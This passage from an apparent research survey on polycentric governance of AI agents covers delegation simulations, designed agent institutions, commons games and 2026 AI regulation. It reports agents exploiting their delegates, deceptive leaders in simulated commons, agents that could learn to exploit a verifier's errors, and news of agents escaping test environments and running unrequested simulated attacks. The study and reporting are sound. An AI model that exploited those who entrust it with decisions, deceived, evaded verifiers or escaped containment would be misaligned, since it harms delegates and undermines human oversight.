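Of the 200 epochs, 117 were polycentric. All ten simulations reached this state, and one remained in it for ten consecutive epochs. No rule required the agents to create a second centre, so this is good evidence that several centres can emerge from self-interested choices. But the arrangements rarely lasted long. Groups attracted members because large groups were cheap, grew to as many as 14 members, lost those they exploited, and formed again.

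The figure of 117 also depends on a lenient definition. An epoch counted as polycentric if at least two groups had three to seven members, whether or not the centres exploited anyone. Six of the 30 agents were therefore enough. On average, only seven to nine agents were in groups of the right size, whereas the theory describes a division that includes all 30. This was partly because the rules allowed at most one new centre to appear between epochs. Both versions began with a single centre, so five centres could not exist before the fifth epoch.

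Exploitation was less common after a decentralised start, but there were only five pairs of simulations. Decisions within a simulation also affected one another, so the thousands of decisions are not independent observations. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore report the results descriptively, and the difference between 52.9 and 42.2 per cent is at most a sign that the starting arrangement matters.

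### Who kept the gains

A share above 100 per cent means that delegates as a group would have been better off on their own. This happened in four of the five simulations that started centralised. In all five that started decentralised, delegates gained slightly.

Centres did so well partly through exploitation and partly because they avoid the cost of giving up control. Even without exploitation, the centre in a group of five saves 0.8 in each round and each of the four delegates gains 0.2, so the centre receives half of the total. In a group of three, an honest centre receives 83 per cent.

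If the centre of the group of five exploits two delegates, it receives an additional 0.8, which brings its share to 100 per cent. The two exploited delegates are each 0.2 worse off than if they were independent, and the other two are each 0.2 better off. The average change is zero, so delegation could look harmless even though half of the delegates lose by it. In the simulations, delegates spent about half of their rounds under exploitation, so centres' shares close to 100 per cent are to be expected.

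### Replacing the members who leave

In the simulations, unlike in the model, a centre could replace the delegates it lost. Free agents could join it immediately, and former delegates could return later. Each time a former delegate was about to choose a group, there was an even chance that its old centre would become available to it again. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues added this rule because permanent bans would have gradually limited the agents' options and might have split the population regardless of the agents' preferences.

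Replacement greatly weakens the threat of exit. If a centre with the parameters above fills the vacancy after one epoch, it bears the higher cost for only five rounds, and the threat deters it only in a group of two, which is too small to attract delegates. To deter the centre in a group of three, the vacancy would have to last three epochs. In a group of seven, it would have to last about 40, twice as long as the simulations ran.

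The range of three to seven therefore does not predict how these agents should behave. Luna began new exploitation in 20.8 per cent of its decisions in groups of that size and in 28.0 per cent in larger ones. The model also predicts more exploitation in larger groups, but the exploitation in smaller groups was not necessarily a mistake, since the centres might have expected replacements. A better test would keep vacancies open for varying periods that the agents know in advance. If exploitation declined as the periods grew longer, this would be direct evidence that lasting losses deter it.

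Another limitation is that exploited delegates had to leave, so the simulations do not show whether agents would recognise abuse and act on it. Customers of a real AI service may stay because they have no good alternative, which would lower α.

The instructions also encouraged selfishness by telling every agent to maximise its own total payoff. They called exploitation "alternative treatment", and a model that would refuse to cheat a person might not recognise the same act under that name. Hamman and colleagues did not tell their human allocators to maximise their own payoffs, and few of the allocators exempted only themselves. The simulations show much more about how models pursue a selfish goal in an abstract game than about whether they would exploit people who had entrusted them with real decisions.

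### The same decisions with a larger model

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then gave Sol the decisions that Luna had faced after the start of each simulation. Sol received the same rules, history and options but did not see Luna's answers, and its own answers did not affect what happened next. This makes the comparison fairer than one between two separate societies, where an early difference could put the models in quite different situations. However, the comparison does not show how a society of Sol agents would develop.

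Both models almost always volunteered to lead, Luna in 96.5 per cent of cases and Sol in 99.2 per cent, across 4,551 decisions. They differed more in how they used power. Across 1,988 decisions by centres, Sol began new exploitation in 41.8 per cent and Luna in 31.8 per cent. The gap was about 16 percentage points in histories with a decentralised start, but only about two points in those with a centralised start.

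The published percentages imply that both models exploited someone in 391 of these cases, only Sol did in 440, only Luna did in 241, and neither did in 916. Sol was therefore not uniformly harsher than Luna, which also targeted a larger share of the available delegates when it did exploit someone (82 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for Sol).

Luna must have exploited most often in groups of two, because its overall rate is higher than its rate in groups of three to seven and its rate in larger groups. This does not fit the model well, since the model predicts the strongest deterrence in groups of two, where a departure doubles the centre's cost. But a delegate in a group of two would be better off alone, so a centre may expect it to leave however the centre behaves. The threat of exit would then do little to deter exploitation.

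The models had to explain each decision, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a statistical method to sort the vocabulary of these explanations into four themes. In the 440 cases where only Sol exploited, the theme of long-term cost increases had an average weight of 67.3 per cent in Luna's explanations and 3.3 per cent in Sol's. The theme that new or returning members could fill the gaps had a weight of 64.5 per cent in Sol's explanations and 15.0 per cent in Luna's.

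Luna's explanations put much more weight on long-term costs than Sol's, even when both models exploited, when neither did, and when only Luna did. The difference may therefore partly reflect how the models write, and it does not establish that Sol exploited more because it was less concerned about costs. The theme of replacement is more closely tied to the decision. Sol's weight on it exceeded Luna's by almost 50 percentage points when only Sol exploited, compared with about 15 when neither did. But as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out, the explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions. The prompt also mentioned replacements, with an instruction for centres to treat them as separate and uncertain.

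If Sol did expect replacements, it may have understood the rules better than Luna. A more capable agent with a selfish goal can be more dangerous simply because it notices that a penalty is weak. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that both models did better than their predecessors in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which included tests for misleading claims about coding work. That result is little indication of how a model would treat its delegates.

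A comparison of two models from one company also cannot show that larger models exploit more. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found no consistent effect of size on social behaviour across model families. Two generations of the Qwen model were the same size, but one cooperated in 7 per cent of rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and the other in all of them. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models from seven providers played similarly in competitive games, but their rates of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 to over 70 per cent. People who delegate to a centre therefore have reason to ask which model runs it, including after every update.

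### Many centres, similar decisions

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish structural polycentricity, in which authority is divided among several centres, from behavioural diversity, in which centres make different decisions in comparable situations. A system can be structurally polycentric without being behaviourally diverse. For example, five centres may have separate members and budgets but all exploit their delegates under the same conditions because they run on the same model.

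A delegate who leaves one centre needs a better one to go to, so the value of exit depends on how independently the centres make their decisions. Suppose that each of five centres exploits its delegates in 30 per cent of epochs. All five do so at once in about 0.2 per cent of epochs if their decisions are independent, but in 30 per cent if their decisions always coincide. The organisation chart and the average rate of exploitation are the same in both cases.

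The models Luna and Sol agreed in 65.7 per cent of the centres' decisions, compared with about 53 per cent expected from unrelated choices made at the same rates. This comparison does not measure how similar centres with the same model are, because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions and nobody gave Luna each decision a second time. If Luna had given the same answer both times in 95 per cent of cases, separate centres running on it would offer little variety. If that figure had been only 70 per cent, much of Luna's disagreement with Sol might be random variation.

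Other experiments suggest that separate copies often decide alike. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models, including Luna, on a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. A predictable player can lose to an opponent who learns their habits, so in equilibrium the first player should choose each option half the time, even if one carries a larger prize. When that prize was large, the models chose the option in 95 to 99.7 per cent of cases, even though they made each decision in a new conversation. In an earlier experiment, 96 per cent of the people also chose it, so similar choices are not unique to machines.

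An offender could exploit this predictability if several centres had to choose whom to inspect. A random-number generator helped the models follow probabilities that somebody else had set, but Foster found that most could still be exploited when they chose their own strategy. An institution would do better to set the inspection odds itself and draw lots.

Similar errors also reduce the value of a second opinion. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents on one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The formula N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, gives this result when ρ is 0.68. Across different models the correlation was about 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Choosing the best models may not solve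 the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes.

The evidence from open-ended writing is more contested. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which found that different models often gave very similar answers to questions with many possible answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same question resemble each other even when their ideas differ. By their measures, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers with different ideas exceeded the earlier study's similarity threshold. The earlier study's own pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Similarity in open-ended writing is also weak evidence that models would govern alike.

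Correlated decisions may sometimes be useful. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, study companies whose AI systems advise many clients in the same game. In one example, a provider that advises 90 per cent of the players in a prisoner's dilemma tells them all to cooperate, because its clients mostly play against each other. A smaller provider tells its clients to defect, and they do better than the cooperators. The model assumes that providers try to maximise their clients' combined payoff, which Shaki and colleagues present as a possible future rather than a description of current systems.

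In the delegation game, if a provider with that goal advised all 30 agents, it would have no reason to prevent exploitation, because exploitation only moves money from one client to another. It would also prefer a single group of 30, because that has the lowest total cost.

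## Designed rules for populations of AI agents, and simulations of them

The agents in the delegation study could form groups and choose leaders, but the researchers' software controlled when they could leave and who could replace them. On the open internet, agents with different owners often meet without such rules. Some researchers have tried to design rules for these encounters, and others have simulated them to see which rules lead agents to cooperate.

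The idea of designing rules for software agents is older than language models. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, developed a formal method for checking whether rules at one level comply with the rules above them, for example whether data retention regulations comply with an EU directive and the EU's charter of fundamental rights. If they do not, a program looks for the smallest changes that would make them comply. The method also covers when a rule change takes legal effect. But somebody has to write every rule in formal logic, which is easier for a deadline than for a duty to act fairly.

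### What existing agent platforms lack

In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) looked for missing institutions in the OpenClaw ecosystem, which includes the social network Moltbook and a registry of skills that agents can acquire. Ruan used the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory that every viable society must secure resources, pursue collective goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divided each of these four functions into four, and each of those into four again, to get 64 yes-or-no questions.

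The ecosystem passed at most 19 per cent of them, or about 12, and the result ranged from 17 to 30 per cent under different assumptions. It had considerable technical infrastructure but almost no active governance, and nothing coordinated the parts. Political institutions and those that maintain shared values were the weakest. Ruan found the same pattern in the wider set of protocols that agents use to communicate and pay each other.

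An ecosystem with a low score may still be governable, because it can rely partly on the courts and laws of the countries where its users live. Ruan also concedes that deceptive agents may treat institutions as obstacles to bypass, so the list specifies what to build and does not predict how agents would behave. Ruan co-designed a system meant to fill such gaps.

### AgentCity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a system designed for agents with many different owners. It has three branches, in which agents make the rules for their joint work, software carries out the rules, and people judge disputes. The rules are smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that anyone can read and that run as written.

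Suppose agents from a dozen firms want to translate a large archive together. One of them proposes how to divide the work and finds at least five sponsors. An official agent publishes data on past performance. The agents then take a straw poll, debate for up to three rounds and rank all the proposals. Each agent has one vote, and at least 60 per cent must take part. The proposal that wins the most head-to-head comparisons goes to an automatic check, which blocks it if, for example, it exceeds the budget.

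Agents then bid for each task. By default, a bid's score is

0.6 × reputation × suitability + 0.4 × (1 − price/budget).

If an agent with a reputation of 0.9 is perfectly suited to the task and asks for 95 per cent of the budget, it scores 0.56. An equally suitable newcomer, which starts with a reputation of 0.5, would have to ask for only 35 per cent to match that score. To limit the advantage of a high reputation, the rules cap each agent's share of the tasks at about 63 per cent when there are at least 15 agents.

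The agent that wins the task must file a tamper-evident record of its work before anyone evaluates that work. Two independent programs compare the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern. If they find an anomaly, the software freezes the work without waiting for a person and refers the case to an Override Panel of at least five people. The panel can lift the freeze, punish the agent's owner by taking part of a deposit, or amend the constitution.

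People set the parameters the system uses to evaluate agents, including the minimum deposit, the weights in the bidding formula and the threshold for a freeze. Agents set budgets, deadlines and quality standards for particular tasks. Agents cannot change their voting procedures, so they have authority only over operational rules.

The panel both judges breaches and amends the constitution, which is a great deal of power for one body. Its members are not allowed to have a connection to a participating agent, and two thirds of them can penalise a colleague. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the design has no remaining defence if the panel is compromised and most agents are hostile. The design also assumes that the official agents running the legislature are trustworthy.

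Giving each agent one vote brings back the problem of copies. AgentCity requires a deposit from every agent and looks for voters whose rankings are suspiciously similar. The similarity check works better with many proposals than with few. If 100 agents ranked five proposals at random, about 41 pairs would submit identical rankings. Honest agents that run on the same model might also appear to be colluding, although their correlated votes would still be a problem for the institution.

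Hardly any of this has been tested. Ruan and Zhang ran pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts, and concluded that the experiment was feasible. The main experiment was still in progress in April 2026, and they reported no results from it. They planned 40 runs with 200 agents each to compare the full system with two partial versions and with no governance. Runs with up to 1,000 agents would follow. Halfway through each of the 40 runs, they would add ten free-riders and a voting bloc of five, remove 20 agents with high reputations, and declare one completed piece of work a failure.

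The researchers predicted that agents would complete at least eight of ten projects under the full system and fewer than four without governance. Stating these predictions in advance makes a failure harder to explain away. But a program with fixed rules will stand in for the human judges, so even a complete success would be little evidence of how a real panel would behave.

### Seven principles and a journal for AI researchers

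Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes seven principles and applies them to science done by AI agents.

| Principle | Application to science |
|---|---|
| Members contribute to what they all use | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others |
| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Editors keep their position through good performance, and authors can appeal |
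| Different functions are separate | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound separately from whether it is important |
| Judgments are diverse and independent | Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families |
| Criticism leads to correction | Replications earn rewards, and a published finding can lose its standing |
| People set the direction | People choose the goals of research, and agents choose the methods |
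| The institution learns | People revise the rules after comparing their effects |

Several of these resemble the principles that Elinor Ostrom found in long-lasting commons. But Törnberg warns that human institutions often depend on lasting identities, while operators can copy, replace or reconfigure agents.

Replacing agents weakens reputation because an operator can discard a bad record. Suppose that each new result counts for a tenth of an agent's reputation in AgentCity. An agent with a reputation of 0.9 that fails every task drops below 0.5 after six failures. Its owner would then do better to register a new agent, if the registry did not notice the connection. Copying agents also weakens reputation, because a good record inherited by a thousand copies is poor evidence of how they will behave in new conditions. An operator can also change an agent's model while keeping its name.

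Short-lived agents also weaken reciprocity. A reviewer who takes trouble over a colleague's paper may expect the same in return, but an agent that exists for only one task cannot return the favour. Törnberg therefore wants to hold lasting human or organisational operators accountable and to keep records of which model did what. Under the rule that operators must review in order to publish, an operator still owes reviews after its agent disappears. Operators might still write superficial reviews or approve one another's work, so someone would have to check the reviews.

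Törnberg proposes testing such rules on matched populations, where the same models do the same tasks with the same resources under different rules. Reviewing might be compulsory in one population and voluntary in another. Researchers could measure how many planted errors each population catches and, separately, whether the agents stay within their mandate, since a rule could improve one and worsen the other. Researchers can rarely compare human societies this cleanly. But the experiments could not establish whether the goals people set were legitimate.

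MoltJournal, which Törnberg designed and operates, is a journal for AI research agents that puts the first five principles into practice. Its constitution is machine-readable, and it logs activities and decisions publicly. Törnberg presents it as an illustration and gives no results, so it is unknown whether its rules produce better science than ordinary rules.

### Punishing a breach or preventing it

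AgentCity punishes some breaches and makes others impossible. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) explains the choice between these methods with an invented example.

On a summer afternoon, an agent for the electricity grid asks an office building to reduce its demand by 120 kilowatts for two hours. The building operator's agent offers 150 kilowatts, because a larger reduction earns more, and plans to cool the building less to reach it. The tenants' agent agrees to let the temperature rise to 27°C, one degree above the usual limit. A higher-level rule sets an absolute limit of 28°C to protect occupants who have no part in the bargaining, including people especially vulnerable to heat.

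Every command must pass through a verifier, a program with a physical model of the building. It predicts that the top floor will reach 27.5°C, plus or minus one degree. Since the temperature could reach 28.5°C, the command does not run. The operator's agent receives the reasons within four seconds and submits a new plan, which delivers 120 kilowatts and cools the building in advance. The new prediction is 26.9°C, or 27.9°C at worst, so the verifier approves the plan.

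The threat of a penalty does little to deter an agent that its operator will delete after one task. The verifier would stop that agent whether or not it expected a penalty, so the occupants would not have to sit in the heat and claim compensation later.

Prevention requires a rule that a machine can check in time. Ghoroghi would block commands when the harm is immediate, falls on people who cannot renegotiate, and is predictable within seconds. A building's carbon emissions are harder to forecast, and a single event matters little, so Ghoroghi would compare them with meter readings afterwards and penalise persistent breaches. A ban on unfair treatment would be much harder to build into an automated verifier than a temperature limit.

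The verifier can also be wrong. If its margin of error were 1.2 degrees instead of one, it would have blocked the second plan too. Agents may learn where its model is inaccurate and exploit the errors. Ghoroghi wants public records of the verifier's accuracy, compensation for wrongful refusals, and appeals to human judges independent of it. These safeguards matter in a polycentric order because whoever controls a verifier that every command must pass through can overrule all the other centres. Ghoroghi reports no experiment, and the margin of one degree is only illustrative.

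### Simulated commons, with and without leaders

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simple simulation for studying AI agents that share a resource. The agents fish in a lake, graze sheep on a pasture or run factories that pollute, and taking too much destroys the resource for everyone. Each simulation has five agents that all run on the same model, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). Even with the best model of the time, the agents preserved the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

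In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added leaders to GovSim. They ran 640 simulations of up to six cycles each, with 8 or 20 agents and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). In the version with elections, four candidates with assigned personalities, from altruistic to competitive, proposed policies in every cycle, and the other agents voted. Everyone then decided privately how much of the shared resource to take, and the leader reported on the results, truthfully or not.

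Across all the simulations, groups with elected leaders harvested 55 per cent more in total than groups without leaders, and lasted more than twice as long. They also harvested about 17 per cent more than groups whose leader the researchers chose. The table gives results for eight GPT-4o agents that the researchers told to be honest.

| Leadership | Total harvest | Runs in which the resource survived |
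|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 0% |
| Elected | 179 | 63% |
| Fixed, average of four types | 167 | 53% |
| Fixed, concerned for the group and itself | 221 | 90% |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 0% |

Elections protected groups from a bad leader, but groups with elections did worse than those with a permanent good leader. The average for fixed leaders depends on how many bad ones the researchers included. The comparison with leaderless groups is also imperfect, because those groups contained only neutral agents, while groups with elections included candidates with assigned personalities. Altruistic candidates took very little for themselves, which would have helped the resource survive whoever won.

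The pool of candidates mattered more when agents were allowed to deceive. With one group-minded candidate, two self-interested ones and one competitive one, GPT-4o groups preserved the resource in five of ten honest runs but only one of ten deceptive runs. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that voting offers limited protection when voters cannot trust what candidates tell them.

Agents can also write their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents that shared a fishery proposed rules and voted on them, and software carried out the result. When fish were abundant, this system raised the share of runs in which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the fishery could not support everyone. Self-government may therefore help a group avoid overuse without helping it decide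 who should bear an unavoidable loss.

Most of these simulations give agents equal rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) lets one agent take everything left in the common pool, so it models unequal power more closely. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers, elections and varying openness about punishment to a game in which agents contribute to a public good. These designs could show whether oversight restrains an agent with formal power over the rest.

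### Contracts, mediators and reputations

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. It tested six models, told to maximise their own points, in four games where each player does best by exploiting the others.

One of these games is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. With repetition, the same two players have a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round, so they can retaliate. With reputation, players get a new partner every round but can see what that partner did recently.

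A mediator plays for anyone who asks it to, following a plan that everyone knows. It might cooperate if both players use it and defect if only one does, so nobody loses by using it. A contract changes the payoffs. For example, if a defector must pay a cooperator 2, defecting yields only 1 and cooperating becomes the better choice. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

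In the table, 0 means agents earned what they would if everyone defected, and 1 means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The last column shows a simulated population in which higher-earning models gradually replaced the others.

| Method | Average of six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 0.23 | Not applicable |
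| Reputation | 0.32 | Not applicable |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All of these methods can in theory support full cooperation, but reputation was by far the weakest in practice, even though nobody copied or replaced the agents or hid their records. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, and extra information about partners' earlier partners made matters worse. Törnberg's remedy of lasting operators may therefore be necessary but not sufficient, because agents must also use the records sensibly.

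Contracts raised the total most, but it was divided unevenly among the models. A version of Gemini 3 Flash without step-by-step reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and the older GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues observe that Claude was sometimes too generous, and they suspect that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. People who negotiate with more capable agents could have the same difficulty, and a court that enforced every contract exactly as written would enforce their bad bargains too.

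Selection favoured cooperation under these methods, which is encouraging because real users also switch to agents that earn more. But selection can also reduce variety, and in one example with contracts it drove out three of the six models. An institution that needs independent monitors might have to pay for some that are less profitable.

### How much applies to populations that include people

The simulations give fairly good evidence that the same agents behave very differently under different rules, and that enforceable commitments help more than reputation alone. They give much less evidence about institutions that people and AI systems share.

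In nearly all the populations, the researchers owned and instructed every agent. Real owners may want different things, refuse to join or challenge a penalty in court. The populations had between two and 20 agents, so one defector was also easy to notice. None of the simulations included people, who need time to read a proposal and may not understand it. Even if people had a right to speak in AgentCity's debates, they might not be able to take part unless the rules slowed the agents down.

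People and AI agents may also respond differently to the same rule. Ruan and Zhang describe a replication of Ostrom's experiments on talking and fining in which language-model agents achieved full efficiency with agreements and sanctions but failed when they could only talk. People in the original experiments gained a lot from talking alone. Replacing discussion with automatic fines might therefore suit the agents but take away something that works for people.

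Most runs were too short to show whether an institution lasts. The groups in Faulkner et al. ran for at most six cycles, and the repeated games in Tewolde et al. lasted five rounds on average. In the experiment where people could move to a community with sanctions, the sanctions reduced earnings at first and increased them only later. Short runs also leave little time for a centre to accumulate power or for members to amend the constitution.

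Results can also change with the model. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let seven agents choose between communities with and without sanctions for 15 rounds, and found that models trained to reason tended to free-ride. In Tewolde and colleagues' games without any added method, recent models defected whether or not they reasoned, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. Many of the models in these studies are now old. An institution that relied on such results would need to repeat the tests whenever its members changed models, and to include in those tests some of the people who would live under the rules.

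## Observation: the bodies that govern AI in 2026

In most of the simulations, one team of researchers wrote the rules and could enforce them on every agent. Companies that build AI models deal with several authorities, which wrote their rules separately and have unequal powers. A few can take a model off the market, while others can test it, ask questions about it or fine its developer afterwards.

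### Powers on paper and in use

The European Commission has the widest formal powers. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

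A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of at most €600 million. If it could gain €200 million by launching a model before finishing the required risk assessment, the fine would deter it only if it saw at least a one in three chance of paying the full amount. That chance depends on what the regulator can find out. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. One complaint in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

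So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

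By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. A case would be legally difficult because the AI Act exempts research activities and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies.

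EU law gives people affected by AI a clearer role in some areas than in others. Since 2 December the EU has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Job applicants must wait longer for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which cover recruitment software. The EU postponed these rules to December 2027, partly because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up their authorities in time, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

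In the United States, the federal government runs a voluntary process under Executive Order 14409, while California imposes binding duties, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state can seek fines. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get state approval before a release. Virkkunen said in November that several states were already investigating the agent incidents.

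Two California bills concern those who check AI developers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify models, and that developers of certified models gain a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct. AB 1405's approach addresses a weakness in SB 813's, since certifiers that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient.

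The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and cannot block a release. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out a simulated attack that nobody had requested. The institute reported this on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began to roll out the model. Customers did not know the result before then, though OpenAI may have.

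Outside evaluators may soon work inside the companies too. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving them access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). These evaluators could notice problems that no regulator hears about, but they will not be independent if the company can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

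Two agreements from the same month have even less force. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), and no court can enforce it. Four days earlier, the US had announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These let the two governments warn each other but not inspect each other's models. In May, China also published its own policy for AI agents, which sets safety baselines and a graded system of governance, according to Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*.

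### A release that one government interrupted

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows which of these powers mattered in practice. Anthropic assessed the models itself, and in its system card of 9 June it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

Later that month, someone reported a way around the models' safeguards, and the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users for 18 days.

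| Body | Power over the release in June | Power over a similar release in December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Withhold or withdraw the models | The same |
| US government | Order a suspension of foreign access | Could try a similar order |
| European Commission | Ask for cooperation | Evaluate, restrict in the EU, fine |
| California | Seek fines for breaches of reporting and publication duties | The same |
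| New York | None yet under the RAISE Act | None until January |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test by agreement and comment | The same |
| Embedded evaluators | Not yet promised | Examine and advise, as far as the company allows |
| White House accord | Not yet signed | External audit, with no legal penalty |
| US–China dialogue | Not yet announced | Exchange information |

In June, only the developer and its own government could stop the models. The order targeted foreigners, but American users also lost access because Anthropic had no system for telling them apart. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the restriction and how anyone could review it. Customers in Europe and Asia lost access because of a decision by a government they had not elected. Their own governments could complain, but none of the other bodies in the table could have ordered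 the models back into service.

By December the Commission could have imposed its own restrictions, so a developer now faces at least two governments that can act separately. This adds a safeguard against a dangerous release, but it does not help users who think a suspension is unjustified, because one government cannot cancel another's order to stop a model.

### Polycentric or fragmented

*Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) describes AI governance as a patchwork with a polycentric institutional landscape, and as a weak regime without a defined centre or hierarchy. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) emphasises fragmentation. To decide which description fits better, it helps to ask whether the bodies share rules, adjust to one another and can constrain one another.

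Shared rules exist mainly inside the EU, where national authorities and the AI Office apply the same law and answer to the same courts. Globally, technical standards are the furthest advanced. In July, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, started a group on identity and trust for AI agents with the backing of 54 governments. But a standard can only describe how to authenticate an agent or what records it must keep, while governments decide who must comply and what happens to those who do not. Governments have not yet agreed on whether to accept one another's model evaluations.

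Agents that work across borders make this harder. Signé and Yee Amezaga argue in *Shaping global governance of AI agents* that agents strain existing models of governance. Huxiu's Chinese account of the article, *从管模型到管行为* (2026), says that agents cross borders by design, so an agent's permission should specify the jurisdictions in which it applies. It also says that affected groups should help to make the rules, but that their views are difficult to turn into technical standards. For example, it is harder to write a standard for treating small suppliers fairly than one for logging every payment.

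There is more evidence of mutual adjustment. Altman matched Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. In the EU, the leaders of the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum met the AI Board in November to discuss how their work fits together. But adjustment can weaken a centre. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms, and Bloomberg warns that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions. If the Commission dropped a sound case to avoid those tensions, it would be adjusting to another centre but weakening its own authority.

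The arrangement does worst on the third test. Governments can constrain companies that want to sell to their citizens, and companies can threaten to keep a model out of a market. But governments have little influence over one another's decisions about AI, as the June suspension showed. The EU is therefore fairly fully polycentric, while the worldwide arrangement is closer to fragmentation, with some channels its parts could use to begin working together.

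Almeida and colleagues want to develop it through local experiments with human supervision, such as the Australian government's GovAI platform, where public servants try out AI tools and document the results. They warn against simply adding layers of software to control other software, which could exclude people further. Local trials could reveal problems that a distant regulator would miss, but they would not give a town much influence over a frontier developer unless many towns agreed to stop buying from it.

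### The older dispute over a central body

In 2018, Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The US vetoed it at the G7, and negotiations moved to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade and environmental treaties to weigh a single body against many.

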